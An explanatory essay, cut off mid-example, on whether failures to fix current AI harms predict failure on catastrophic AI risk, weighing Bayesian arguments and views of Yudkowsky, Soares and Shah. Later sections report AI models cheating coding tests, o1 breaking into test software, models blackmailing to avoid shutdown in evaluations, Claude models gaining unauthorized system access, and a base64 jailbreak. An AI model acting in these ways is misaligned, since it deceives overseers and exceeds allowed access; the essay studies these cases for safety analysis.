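# Do failures to fix current AI harms predict failure on catastrophic AI risks?

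## The question and how a track record can count as evidence

AI governance is the study and practice of deciding how societies develop, use and control artificial intelligence. People in the field disagree about what its first decade implies for more dangerous AI. Since the mid-2010s governments and companies have had to deal with software that discriminates, false and manipulative material online, and automated surveillance, and many of their attempts have gone badly. Some observers predict from this history that institutions that could not fix a biased hiring program will not contain a machine that can outwit them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a "law of continued failure", which holds that a system that fails massively and obviously does not become competent the next time it is prodded. Others reply that the two problems differ too much for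 failure on one to predict failure on the other.

Current harms are the damage that AI systems already do, here chiefly discrimination, misinformation and surveillance. For example, police may arrest the wrong man because a face-recognition program matched him to a security-camera image. Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, either through misuse or by acting on its own. Misuse could include a terrorist group making a contagious pathogen with a model's help. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes the standard worry about AI acting on its own, which is that a system at least as capable as people, with goals at odds with human values, takes control away from them.

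Research on current harms is mostly called AI ethics, and research on catastrophic risk is mostly called AI safety. The two groups seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to grade 3,555 papers on how far each took up the other field's concerns, and 95.4% fell in the category they call disengagement. So the people who know the record on current harms best are seldom the ones who estimate catastrophic risk. The two fields' concerns overlap more than their co-authorship does. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three areas of AI risk concerned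 them most up to 2030, and 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks while 22.1% picked disinformation.

Institutional capacity is the ability of governments, companies and international bodies to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. The face-recognition case shows how to split this ability further. Suppose the software makes more errors on dark-skinned faces. Nobody will notice unless someone measures the errors for each group. The police chief, the vendor or the city council then has to want to act, which means spending money or giving up a tool they like. Next, the council, the police union and the vendor have to agree on a rule, and any of them may be able to block it. Finally, inspectors have to carry out the rule at each station.

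A breakdown at one of these steps is weak evidence about the others because they require different things, such as statisticians to measure error rates and votes to pass an ordinance. An early breakdown also leaves the later steps untested. If the council never adopts a rule, outsiders can't learn whether the inspectors would have been any good. Even institutions that are decent at every step can fail often. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, all four would succeed only 41% of the time. Forecasting from a failure therefore requires asking which step failed and whether that step would be as hard when the danger is mass death. For example, if a council ignored wrongful arrests because its members never expected to suffer one, that is evidence about its motives but very little evidence about its competence.

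Readers easily confuse the question of whether past failures predict future ones with an older dispute over whether talk of extinction distracts from current harms. That dispute is about where attention goes, and a person can take any side in it and still answer yes or no to the question here. Häggström, whose own sympathies lie with AI safety, found that the complaint about distraction comes overwhelmingly from the AI ethics side. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made participants more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. There were signs in the second experiment that participants saw those harms as less serious,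 but the third, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce this. The experiments measured individual attitudes, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulation as still open.

### When a bad record is evidence, and how much

Here, institutions "fail" if they do not respond adequately to catastrophic AI risk and "cope" if they do. Failing in this sense does not guarantee catastrophe, because an unprepared world might get lucky or the engineering might turn out to be easy. A poor record on current harms is evidence that institutions will fail only if such a record is more probable in a world where they will fail than in one where they will cope. This condition appears as the Weak Likelihood Principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003). If a decade of biased algorithms was equally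 likely in both worlds, it is not evidence either way, however bad it was.

We can calculate this with Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 30% chance means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

odds of failing, given the record = prior odds of failing × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(record, if we will fail) / P(record, if we will cope)

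In an example with invented numbers, someone starts with a 30% estimate that institutions will fail on catastrophic AI risks. She thinks a record this poor on current harms had a 90% chance of occurring if institutions are going to fail and a 60% chance if they are going to cope, since a society that copes with a mortal threat may well have neglected lesser ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises her odds of failure from 0.43 to 0.64 and her estimate from 30% to 39%.

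A colleague puts the second figure at 0.3, because he doubts that a society capable of coping would have let these problems run for ten years. His ratio is therefore 3, which raises his odds to 1.29 and his estimate to 56%. The two agree on every fact in the history. Their estimates of 39% and 56% differ only because they disagree about how often institutions that are going to cope would have mishandled the earlier problems.

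Her figures also imply how she would have responded to a good record. It would have had a probability of 0.1 in the failing world and 0.4 in the coping one, a ratio of 0.25, which would have lowered her estimate from 30% to about 10%. The bad record, which she thought more likely anyway, raises her estimate by only nine points. Pessimists who say they expected nothing better from these institutions are conceding, perhaps unintentionally, that they learned little from the bad record.

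The starting probability also matters. In the encyclopedia's example, learning that a randomly chosen American was at least 75 years old multiplies the odds that this person died in 2000 by about ten. That is strong evidence, but the probability of death rises only from 0.9% to 8%, because so few people die in any one year. Likewise, a reader who began at 2% for institutional failure would end near 6% even with the colleague's ratio of 3. People with very different starting probabilities can still agree on the ratio, and an argument about the track record is really about that ratio.

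For a medical test, doctors can look up the ratio, which is the share of sick patients who test positive divided by the share of healthy patients who do. Nobody has a sample of societies that have faced advanced AI, so the 0.6 and the 0.3 have to come from analogy.

### Why ten failures are not ten pieces of evidence

The pessimistic case usually comes as a list of failures. Applying the likelihood ratio once for each failure is valid only if the failures are independent within each world, so that once we know which world we are in, one failure makes the next no more likely. Under that assumption, ten failures at 1.5 each would multiply the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and raise the 30% estimate to 96%.

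Several failures of AI policy can share one cause. A single deadlocked legislature can fail to pass a privacy law, a law on automated hiring and a law on political deepfakes. One business model, selling advertisements against people's attention, can lead to both the spread of falsehoods and the tracking of users. An observer who counts these as separate failures counts the same deadlock and the same incentive more than once. Press coverage adds to the overcounting, because a dozen articles about one scandal can look like a dozen scandals. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) reviews literature that includes the same mistake in data integration, where people take agreement between sources that copied from each other as independent confirmation.

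Statisticians have a correction. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, with *n* items that all have the same correlation ρ with one another (0 for no connection, 1 for complete duplication), that smaller number is

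effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Researchers who run trials in schools use the same expression. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* explains that, because students in one seminar group resemble each other, a trial that assigns whole groups to a treatment needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many students as one that assigns individuals, where m is the group size.

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derives the formula for forecasters. In one example, two equally reliable and slightly overconfident forecasters give an event a 70% and an 80% chance, and the person combining their views starts at 50%. If the forecasters are independent, they reinforce each other and the combined estimate is 88%. If their correlation is 0.95, the estimate is 76%, because the second opinion mostly repeats the first.

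With a correlation of 0.5, ten failures count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Using that effective number as the exponent on the ratio of 1.5 gives 47% where the naive count gave 96%. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between failures | Effective number out of ten | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 47% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |

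Adding more failures to the list adds little evidence. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, which is 2 when the correlation is 0.5. Even a thousand such failures would leave the estimate at 49%.

The exponent is a rough heuristic. Kahn's result holds when the evidence consists of forecasts whose log-odds follow a bell curve, but policy failures are yes-or-no events, for which the correlation alone does not determine the answer. If one common cause decides all ten cases together half the time, and each case is decided independently the other half, the correlation is 0.5 and an exact calculation gives 47%, the same as the heuristic. If instead all ten cases share an unknown failure rate that follows a beta distribution (the usual choice), the correlation can again be 0.5, but the answer is about 55%, still far below 96%.

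No one has measured the correlation between failures in AI policy either. In educational research most values fall between 0 and 0.20, although the range is wide. Failures that share a legislature and a business model are probably more alike than students who share a seminar, but that is a guess. It is safer to infer the direction of the effect than its size. When Kahn simulated groups of up to ten forecasters, the method that treated them as independent matched the best alternative at zero correlation, but its accuracy fell steeply as the correlation and the number of forecasters rose. An eleventh failure from the same legislature therefore adds very little evidence to a list, while a failure under another legal system, or in a company that does not depend on advertising, adds much more.

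### Which cases to compare, and which ones anyone sees

History is the obvious source for the likelihoods. We can look at past dangers that institutions handled well and count how often the same institutions had earlier done badly on smaller problems. But it is hard to decide which dangers belong in the sample. The set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable is called a reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it is a base rate. Different reference classes give different base rates. For example, a fifty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of fifty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, and the risk of death is different in each.

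Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The philosopher Wesley Salmon asked for classes so uniform that no further division would change the frequency of the outcome. That standard is sensible, but nobody can check whether a class meets it with only a handful of historical cases. More data helps in some settings. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for a forecaster who makes predictions about many individuals at once. The same tools cannot solve it for a single case, such as the arrival of AI that could escape human control.

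A forecaster could group that case with attempts to regulate digital technology, which already include the harms on the pessimists' list. It could also be grouped with nuclear and biological weapons, pandemics, or factories and hospitals, where investigators can compare the rates of small mishaps and disasters. There is no formula for choosing among these groups, but a forecaster can state which of the four steps makes the cases alike. For example, arms control may be a fair guide to whether rival states can agree, but a poor guide to whether a regulator can notice a fault in software.

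Whatever the class, the cases that come to mind are not a fair sample of it. A wrongful arrest produces a plaintiff, a lawsuit and a headline, but when a company finds in testing that a product discriminates and quietly drops it, there is no victim and usually no story. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that institutions mishandle 90 of every 100 problems in the failing world and 60 of every 100 in the coping world, and that the public hears about 90% of failures but only 10% of successes. In the failing world the public then hears of 81 failures and 1 success, a failure rate of 99%. In the coping world it hears of 54 failures and 4 successes, a failure rate of 93%, so the two worlds look almost the same to someone who follows the news. A failure picked from the visible cases has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, compared with the 1.5 that the true rates would give, and it raises the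 30% estimate only to 31%.

Knowing the total number of problems would correct this distortion. An observer who knew that there had been 100 problems in all could compare 81 known failures with 54 and recover the ratio of 1.5. That requires a list of cases compiled without regard to how they ended, such as every bill a legislature considered or every product a regulator reviewed. Such lists are much rarer than lists of scandals. The distortion can also make the record look better than it is, because some failures may never be listed. For example, job applicants screened out by a program seldom learn that a program rejected them.

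## The case that failure carries over

Even a complete and fair list of past failures would not explain why one failure should make another more likely. Pessimists offer three reasons: institutions keep their defects, they have already failed at an easier problem, and the causes of today's harms will also operate in a catastrophe. Each argument depends on different facts.

### Institutions that keep their defects

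Yudkowsky stated the law of continued failure in October 2017, while arguing against people who wanted to put off work on alignment until there was a clear sign that human-level AI was near. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Yudkowsky's example was a country that uses a nine-digit number, in plain text, as each person's password for bank accounts and credit applications, a description that fits the American Social Security number. He predicted that if a hundred million of these numbers leaked, the country would still not fix the system, because a country able to react well to the leak would have been able to avoid creating such a system.

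He restricted the law to systems that fail massively and obviously. An organisation that gets only one or two steps wrong may well correct itself. But people who make many mistakes at once do not know which of their beliefs are wrong, so even with a stronger motive they do not know what to change. He also cited early fundraising at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group he co-founded that later turned to alignment. People who had donated one year were likely to donate the next, while those who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to a year later.

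The law has a sound statistical basis, which an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose that half of all institutions are strong and have an 80% chance of fixing a problem each time it occurs, while the other half are weak and have a 10% chance. An outsider who cannot tell them apart would give an unknown institution a 45% chance. If it fails once, the probability that it is weak rises from 50% to 82%, and the outsider's estimate of its chance at the next attempt falls to 23%, even though the institution itself has not changed.

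That calculation assumes the next attempt is at the same problem, as in the password example, where the same authorities face the same flaw again. Extending the law from biased algorithms to catastrophe also requires assuming that institutions weak on one are usually weak on the other. If an institution's strength on the new problem is the same as on the old one in half of all cases, and unrelated to it in the rest, one failure on the old problem lowers the chance of success on the new one from 45% to 34%. That is about half the drop expected when the problem is the same.

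Yudkowsky's argument did not include this premise or need it. The failure he had in mind was the way respected people talked about advanced AI. He complained that they diverted discussions of existential risk to the security of self-driving cars, and he predicted that heads of AI laboratories would still be calling biased loan decisions the real concern when advanced AI was almost complete. He treated bias as a change of subject and did not use society's failure to fix it as evidence, so people who cite the law for that purpose are adding to it.

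Another difficulty comes from an experiment that Yudkowsky himself described. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students alone in the room responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. The students were equally competent in both conditions, but those with the actors might have looked foolish if they reacted. If institutions sometimes fail for the same reason, an event that makes alarm socially acceptable could change what they do without making them more competent.

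Yudkowsky answered that no such event will come in time, because people will be able to dispute every sign of advanced AI until it exists. He also doubted that motivation can produce complicated correct reasoning in people who do not already reason that way. The law therefore rests partly on a forecast of how AI will arrive. Applying it also requires judging in advance which failures count as massive and obvious. Otherwise, whenever an institution reforms itself, a defender of the law can say the institution was never failing badly enough for the law to apply.

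### The pandemic as a practice run

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, made an argument comparing two different problems, biological risk and AI. Early in 2021 he had advised colleagues to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risk, because it was a practice run for AI. His main test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly to study it. He thought a ban should have been easy after Covid-19, since only a few scientists were behind the research. He expected AI to be harder because enormous economic interests favour rushing ahead and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. By late 2022 he judged that the effort on biological risk had achieved approximately nothing, though several readers disputed this.

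We can model institutional capacity as a single quantity, *c*, and give each task a difficulty, *d*. Institutions succeed at a task when *c* is at least as large as *d*.

c < d(pandemics), because governments failed

d(pandemics) < d(AI), because AI is the harder problem

therefore c < d(AI)

The argument is valid, so if its premises are true, its conclusion is certain. In Bayesian terms, the premises imply a world that will cope with AI could not have failed on pandemics, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. Few people would be certain of the conclusion after one episode, which suggests that they doubt at least one of the premises.

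One commenter on Soares's post relayed the objection that government competence is not a single quantity, since a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another that is objectively easier. On that view, there was still some hope, perhaps 10%, that governments would behave sensibly about AI. Another commenter thought that a government's response depends on factors such as whether the danger threatens the decision-makers personally, how sudden the harm is and whether workable options already exist.

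We can build this objection into the model by giving institutions a separate capacity for each of the four steps: noticing a problem, wanting to act, agreeing on a rule and carrying it out. An institution then succeeds at a task only if its capacity is high enough at every step. Suppose that a government scores 4 out of 10 for wanting to act, and that a ban on risky virus research requires a 6 because few officials feel threatened by it. The ban fails. If the same officials are so frightened of AI that a 3 is enough, we can't predict anything about AI at this step from the ban's failure. AI may still be the harder problem overall, since noticing that a system is deceiving its developers could require a 9. If the government's capacity to notice problems is lower than that, it would fail on AI too, but for a reason we could not have learned from the failed ban.

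One of Soares's defenders argued that AI is harder than anything governments have ever managed, so we shouldn't put much hope in them without a sign that somebody can make a government perform better than any has before. The argument was that the pandemic offered a rare chance to look for that sign, and it did not appear. This is reasonable, but it changes what the test measured. A campaign by a small group of outsiders may fail because the government is incapable or because the outsiders have little influence. Soares himself had some sympathy for the idea that the advisers were too junior and would have more influence in twenty years, though he doubted that good advisers have much effect.

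Whether one quantity is a fair approximation is partly an empirical question, and industries that record both minor accidents and disasters can help test it. People who replace the pandemic in Soares's comparison with bias or misinformation face a further problem. Soares compared two risks of mass death, while their version works only if bias and misinformation are easier to deal with than catastrophic AI.

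Current AI harms are probably easier to fix than catastrophic risks as engineering problems. A biased program leaves errors that a statistician can count, it does not try to hide them, and its makers can try again if the first repair fails. It is much less clear which problem is easier politically. People disagree about what a fair hiring program would do and about who may declare a political claim false, while almost nobody wants a machine to kill them. The officials who could fix a biased welfare program are seldom among its victims, but a catastrophe would harm them too. On the other hand, people whom an algorithm has already harmed can sue and protest, and the victims of a future catastrophe cannot. The argument that failure on an easier problem predicts failure on a harder one therefore applies to bias mainly where the obstacle was technical.

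### Causes that both problems share

Shared causes link current harms to catastrophic risks more directly, without requiring anyone to rank problems by difficulty. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) responded to critics of a public statement they had helped to organise. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the critics thought it distracted from present harms. Brauner and Chan answered that both problems arise partly because developers do not know how to design systems that reliably behave as intended, and partly because competitive pressure combined with limited accountability leads organisations to deploy systems without enough safety checks.

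Their example of the technical cause is a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but need is hard to measure, so the program predicted each patient's future health-care costs instead. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The program therefore predicted lower costs for Black patients and ranked them lower, although it did not use race as an input. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

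The program predicted costs well, as its designers had asked. Costs usually tracked what the designers wanted to measure, but they did not check the cases where the two differed. The same mechanism operates in much more capable systems. Chatbot developers want good answers, but in training they reward answers that score well with human evaluators. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) describes one result, in which playful answers scored well and ChatGPT developed a habit of bringing up goblins. OpenAI responded by instructing the next model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless clearly relevant.

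Developers want coding models to write software that works, but they measure whether it passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes evaluations in which researchers gave models coding problems that had no honest solution, so any model that passed the tests must have cheated. Many models did. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* collects similar cases. In one, OpenAI's o1 was taking a hacking test when one of the target computers failed to start, and the model broke into the software running the test and used it to get the answer. MIRI campaigns against the race to build such systems and chose cases that support its position, so the list shows that these failures happen but is little help in estimating how often.

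These examples also show how the problem can grow with capability. The hospital program could only predict costs, not change them, while a model that writes and runs code can look for ways to raise its own score. The hospital program's fault was also easier to repair, because Obermeyer and colleagues could use medical records to compare the program's rankings with how sick patients really were. Together with the manufacturer, they changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, which cut the bias by 84%. That repair depended on an independent measure of what the hospitals wanted. Such a measure will be harder to find if a model does work that its supervisors cannot judge, or recognises a test and behaves well until it is over.

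In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, concluded from the chatbot's failures that the world's leading AI companies could not control their own products. OpenAI had worked hard to stop ChatGPT from giving offensive or dangerous answers, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's judgments of a model's answers into rewards and penalties. Users still found thousands of ways around the restrictions. For example, ChatGPT would explain how to start a car without its key if the request was encoded in base64. The companies admitted to Alexander that they had no better method in reserve for smarter models.

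Alexander expected OpenAI to solve its immediate problem by finding failures and training them away. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had needed about 6,000 corrected examples to halve the failure rate of a story-writing model. If each further 6,000 halved it again, as Alexander thought possible, 60,000 examples would reduce the rate to about a thousandth of the original. That would be low enough for a chatbot that sometimes insults people, but not for a system whose first serious failure kills millions, or for one that behaves well only while people are watching. Alexander hoped that the early failures would be small. He also urged people who want less racist AI and people who fear a catastrophe to work together, since neither group can get what it wants until companies learn to control their systems.

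His argument survives the improvement of chatbots since 2022, because it depends on how much harm a single failure does. But for the same reason, misbehaviour by today's models is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and said he remained very worried about future ones. If good behaviour by current models does so little to reassure him, bad behaviour should not have made him much more worried. Likewise, a bad record from institutions should not make pessimists much more worried if they expected one all along.

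### Do the repairs carry over?

Researchers can now study the technical cause directly by training a model to behave well in one kind of situation and testing it in another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce misbehaviour that earlier tests had exposed. Those tests give an AI model a strong goal in a fictional setting and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3%, and roughly three times as much material reduced it to about 1%.

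Even the large reduction could mislead, because training on cases like the test did not lower misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. It made the fault harder to detect without removing much of it. The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which it advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, which look nothing like the test. This produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much material, and the resulting model also did better in a broad audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how the model should think and act), together with stories about AI systems that behave well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In these experiments, teaching the reasons for good behaviour carried over better than training on the behaviour itself.

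A related method did not work at OpenAI. In March 2026, its researchers reported that they had trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that make the right choice, and a second copy on documents about systems that make the wrong one. The two models differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but they did not differ significantly on average on realistic tasks that they carried out themselves. On a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad examples behaved better, and OpenAI had no good explanation for this. The researchers used only one collection of documents and left out the usual safety training to isolate the documents' effect, so the result is stronger evidence against this version of the method than against the whole approach.

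What a model learns from examples also depends on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could learn different values depending on the earlier documents. Developers therefore cannot tell from the examples alone what a model will learn from them.

The most encouraging result comes from AI systems that do the research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to train away ten kinds of misbehaviour. The best methods reduced all ten. These methods also worked on a benchmark that the system had not trained for, in long audit conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight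 hours each. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the ten include privacy violations, so the same procedure can treat both a current harm and a fault, such as deception, that matters for catastrophic risk. But all ten already had public benchmarks, which means that people had noticed the problems and worked out how to measure them before the automated researchers began.

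In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Failures may also become harder to notice. Models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what happens inside them, which is partly why Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies their internals. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

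Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a failure can go unnoticed for months. During security tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems on four occasions. Their instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the tests to the open internet. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August because its first search had missed a batch of records. A later search of 481 million records found no other case as serious. Because of the setup error, the incidents are weaker evidence about the models' intentions than about Anthropic's ability to notice such failures.

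Together, the experiments support a narrower claim than Brauner and Chan's. Developers can often make a model behave as they intend, but they cannot yet know in advance how widely a given fix will apply. These results also make older harms weaker evidence. In 2019, the hospital program's cost predictions were a useful sign that developers might not get what they intend from AI. They add little for anyone who now has direct measurements of how alignment training works on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

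No comparable experiment exists for competitive pressure, so past conduct is better evidence there. Brauner and Chan point to Microsoft, which rushed out a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users, and to the Dutch tax authority, which used automated risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. The causes differ somewhat, since Microsoft had rivals, while the tax authority had none and was trying to work more efficiently. In both cases, much of the damage fell on people outside the organisation.

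That condition could be even stronger in a catastrophe. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion by releasing a model early, but the release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and the release looks profitable. Its managers might hold back because the catastrophe would kill them too, a motive the vendor of a biased hospital program never had. But each of them might also reason that a rival will release a similar model anyway. A government could remove the incentive by requiring approval before release, so the argument from competition depends on whether governments want to act and can agree on a rule.

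## The case that the two problems are too different to compare

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has cited the response to biased algorithms as a reason for optimism. In an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he noted that a great deal of fairness research followed once people noticed that AI systems were unfair. Companies kept deploying unfair systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was the correct decision for society because the systems' benefits outweighed the harm from their unfairness.

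About five months later, Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter 80 summarised that interview and three others with researchers who expected people to solve AI safety more or less by default. One reader replied that machine-learning researchers tend to try random fixes until something seems to work. The reader's example was a popular type of image generator that left out whole classes of images. Researchers kept using it without really solving the problem, and the reader feared that they would gloss over safety problems in the same way. Shah answered that people do this when the results don't immediately matter, and that users of image generators may only have wanted good-looking pictures.

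Shah then asked the reader to imagine extremely compelling evidence that any AI system run with more than a certain amount of computing power would kill everyone. Surely, he argued, nobody would ignore that. In his view, how people respond to a problem depends on how compelling the evidence is and how bad the problem would be, both for society and for the people who decide on deployment. He wrote that nobody thinks bias has been solved, but people deploy biased systems because the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. He thought the long-term danger would be far worse but is not obviously real. If it is real, he expected evidence to accumulate and people to take the danger seriously once it was clear.

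If he is right, a society that will cope with catastrophic AI risk would be almost as likely to have tolerated biased algorithms as one that will fail. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, so the bad record on current harms would hardly change anyone's estimate of whether society will cope.

Shah's explanation fits some harms better than others. The designers of the hospital program that ranked Black patients too low had not checked for the disparity, so they did not weigh it against the program's benefits. Higher stakes would have helped only if someone had already suspected a problem. It also matters who gets the benefits. A lender may keep using a biased program because the program helps society on balance, or because the lender gains while rejected applicants bear the losses. In the second case, the bias is evidence of an incentive that a developer of dangerous AI might share.

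In 2019, Shah estimated an about 90% chance that AI systems pursuing their own goals would not cause human extinction, even without extra work by longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future). He called the figure extremely rough. It depended heavily on a gradual takeoff, in which AI becomes more capable through a series of visible steps. He put the chance of doom at about 70% if AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he said he hardly knew what such a world would look like.

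Taken at face value, Shah's estimates of a 10% total risk and a 70% risk given a sudden takeoff imply that he gave a sudden takeoff at most about a 14% chance (0.10/0.70). A reader who agrees with him about institutions but gives a sudden takeoff a 50% chance would put the total risk at 35% or more.

By September 2026 Shah was at Google DeepMind, where he and Anca Dragan wrote an essay, published by the new DeepMind Institute, about models' written reasoning, which people can monitor for signs of scheming. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report, they saw a worrying decline in how transparent this reasoning was in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They warned that competition could weaken companies' incentive to improve transparency, and thought regulation could help. DeepMind competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in criticizing OpenAI's models. Still,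 Shah had said in 2019 that he was less worried than most researchers about competition making accidents more likely. He and Dragan also thought that companies could keep building more capable models if they designed them to be transparent.

### Differences that may make catastrophe easier to govern

Shah worried less about competition because he thought the harm from racing was large compared with the gain. A company that races gains a little more power over the future but makes extinction a little more likely, which he considered a bad trade for the company itself. He thought nuclear rivalry was different because each side needs to be able to threaten the other, while an AI that destroys humanity also destroys whoever built it.

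Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company's payoff is its share of influence over the future multiplied by the chance that humanity survives. If the company is cautious, it has a 50% share and humanity has a 90% chance of survival. Racing would raise its share to 51% but lower humanity's chance of survival to 87%.

cautious: 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.450

racing: 0.51 × 0.87 = 0.444

Caution is slightly better. Shah named two conditions that would worry him more, and either one makes racing the better choice. If racing would give the company a 90% share, its payoff from racing rises to 0.78. If the company does not believe in the danger and thinks racing lowers the chance of survival only to 89.9%, its payoff from a 51% share is 0.458. A single sceptical company could therefore start a race that every other company wants to avoid.

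AI Impacts summarised Shah as thinking that developers would also be careful because extinction would be just as bad for them as for everyone else. But each developer has only one life to lose, just as a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a manager would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying for $10,000 and will get a $1 million bonus for releasing a model early. If the release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, the bonus more than compensates the manager for the personal risk, although the expected number of deaths is eight million. Self-interest also restrains decision-makers less when a catastrophe would kill millions of people but probably not them, such as an epidemic that starts in a distant country.

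Preventing catastrophic risks also means supervising fewer organisations. A rule against biased algorithms has to reach every employer, bank and police department that uses one, while only a few companies train frontier models. Five companies are easier to inspect than fifty thousand, but the inspectors would need a much higher success rate. If 90% of employers obey a rule on fair hiring, most of the harm probably disappears, but one frontier developer that disobeys a safety rule could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of five developers has an independent 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them do is 59%, and with fifty developers it is 0.5%.

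The number of developers may not stay small. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and many people already know the core techniques. They estimate that the models available to the public trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. If they are right, controlling a handful of companies would work only for a time, and a government would then have to control a much larger group.

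### Disagreement about what is fair

People who all want a fair algorithm may still want incompatible things. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why, using programs that predict which defendants will commit another crime. Four quantities describe how such a program performs in one group of people:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who do reoffend.
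- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

Once we know any three of these, we can calculate the fourth:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a share *p* of the group reoffends, the program correctly flags *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. It makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Dividing the wrong flags, as a share of the group, by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate.

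Suppose the program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 50% in one group and 30% in the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 200 of 500 | 120 of 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

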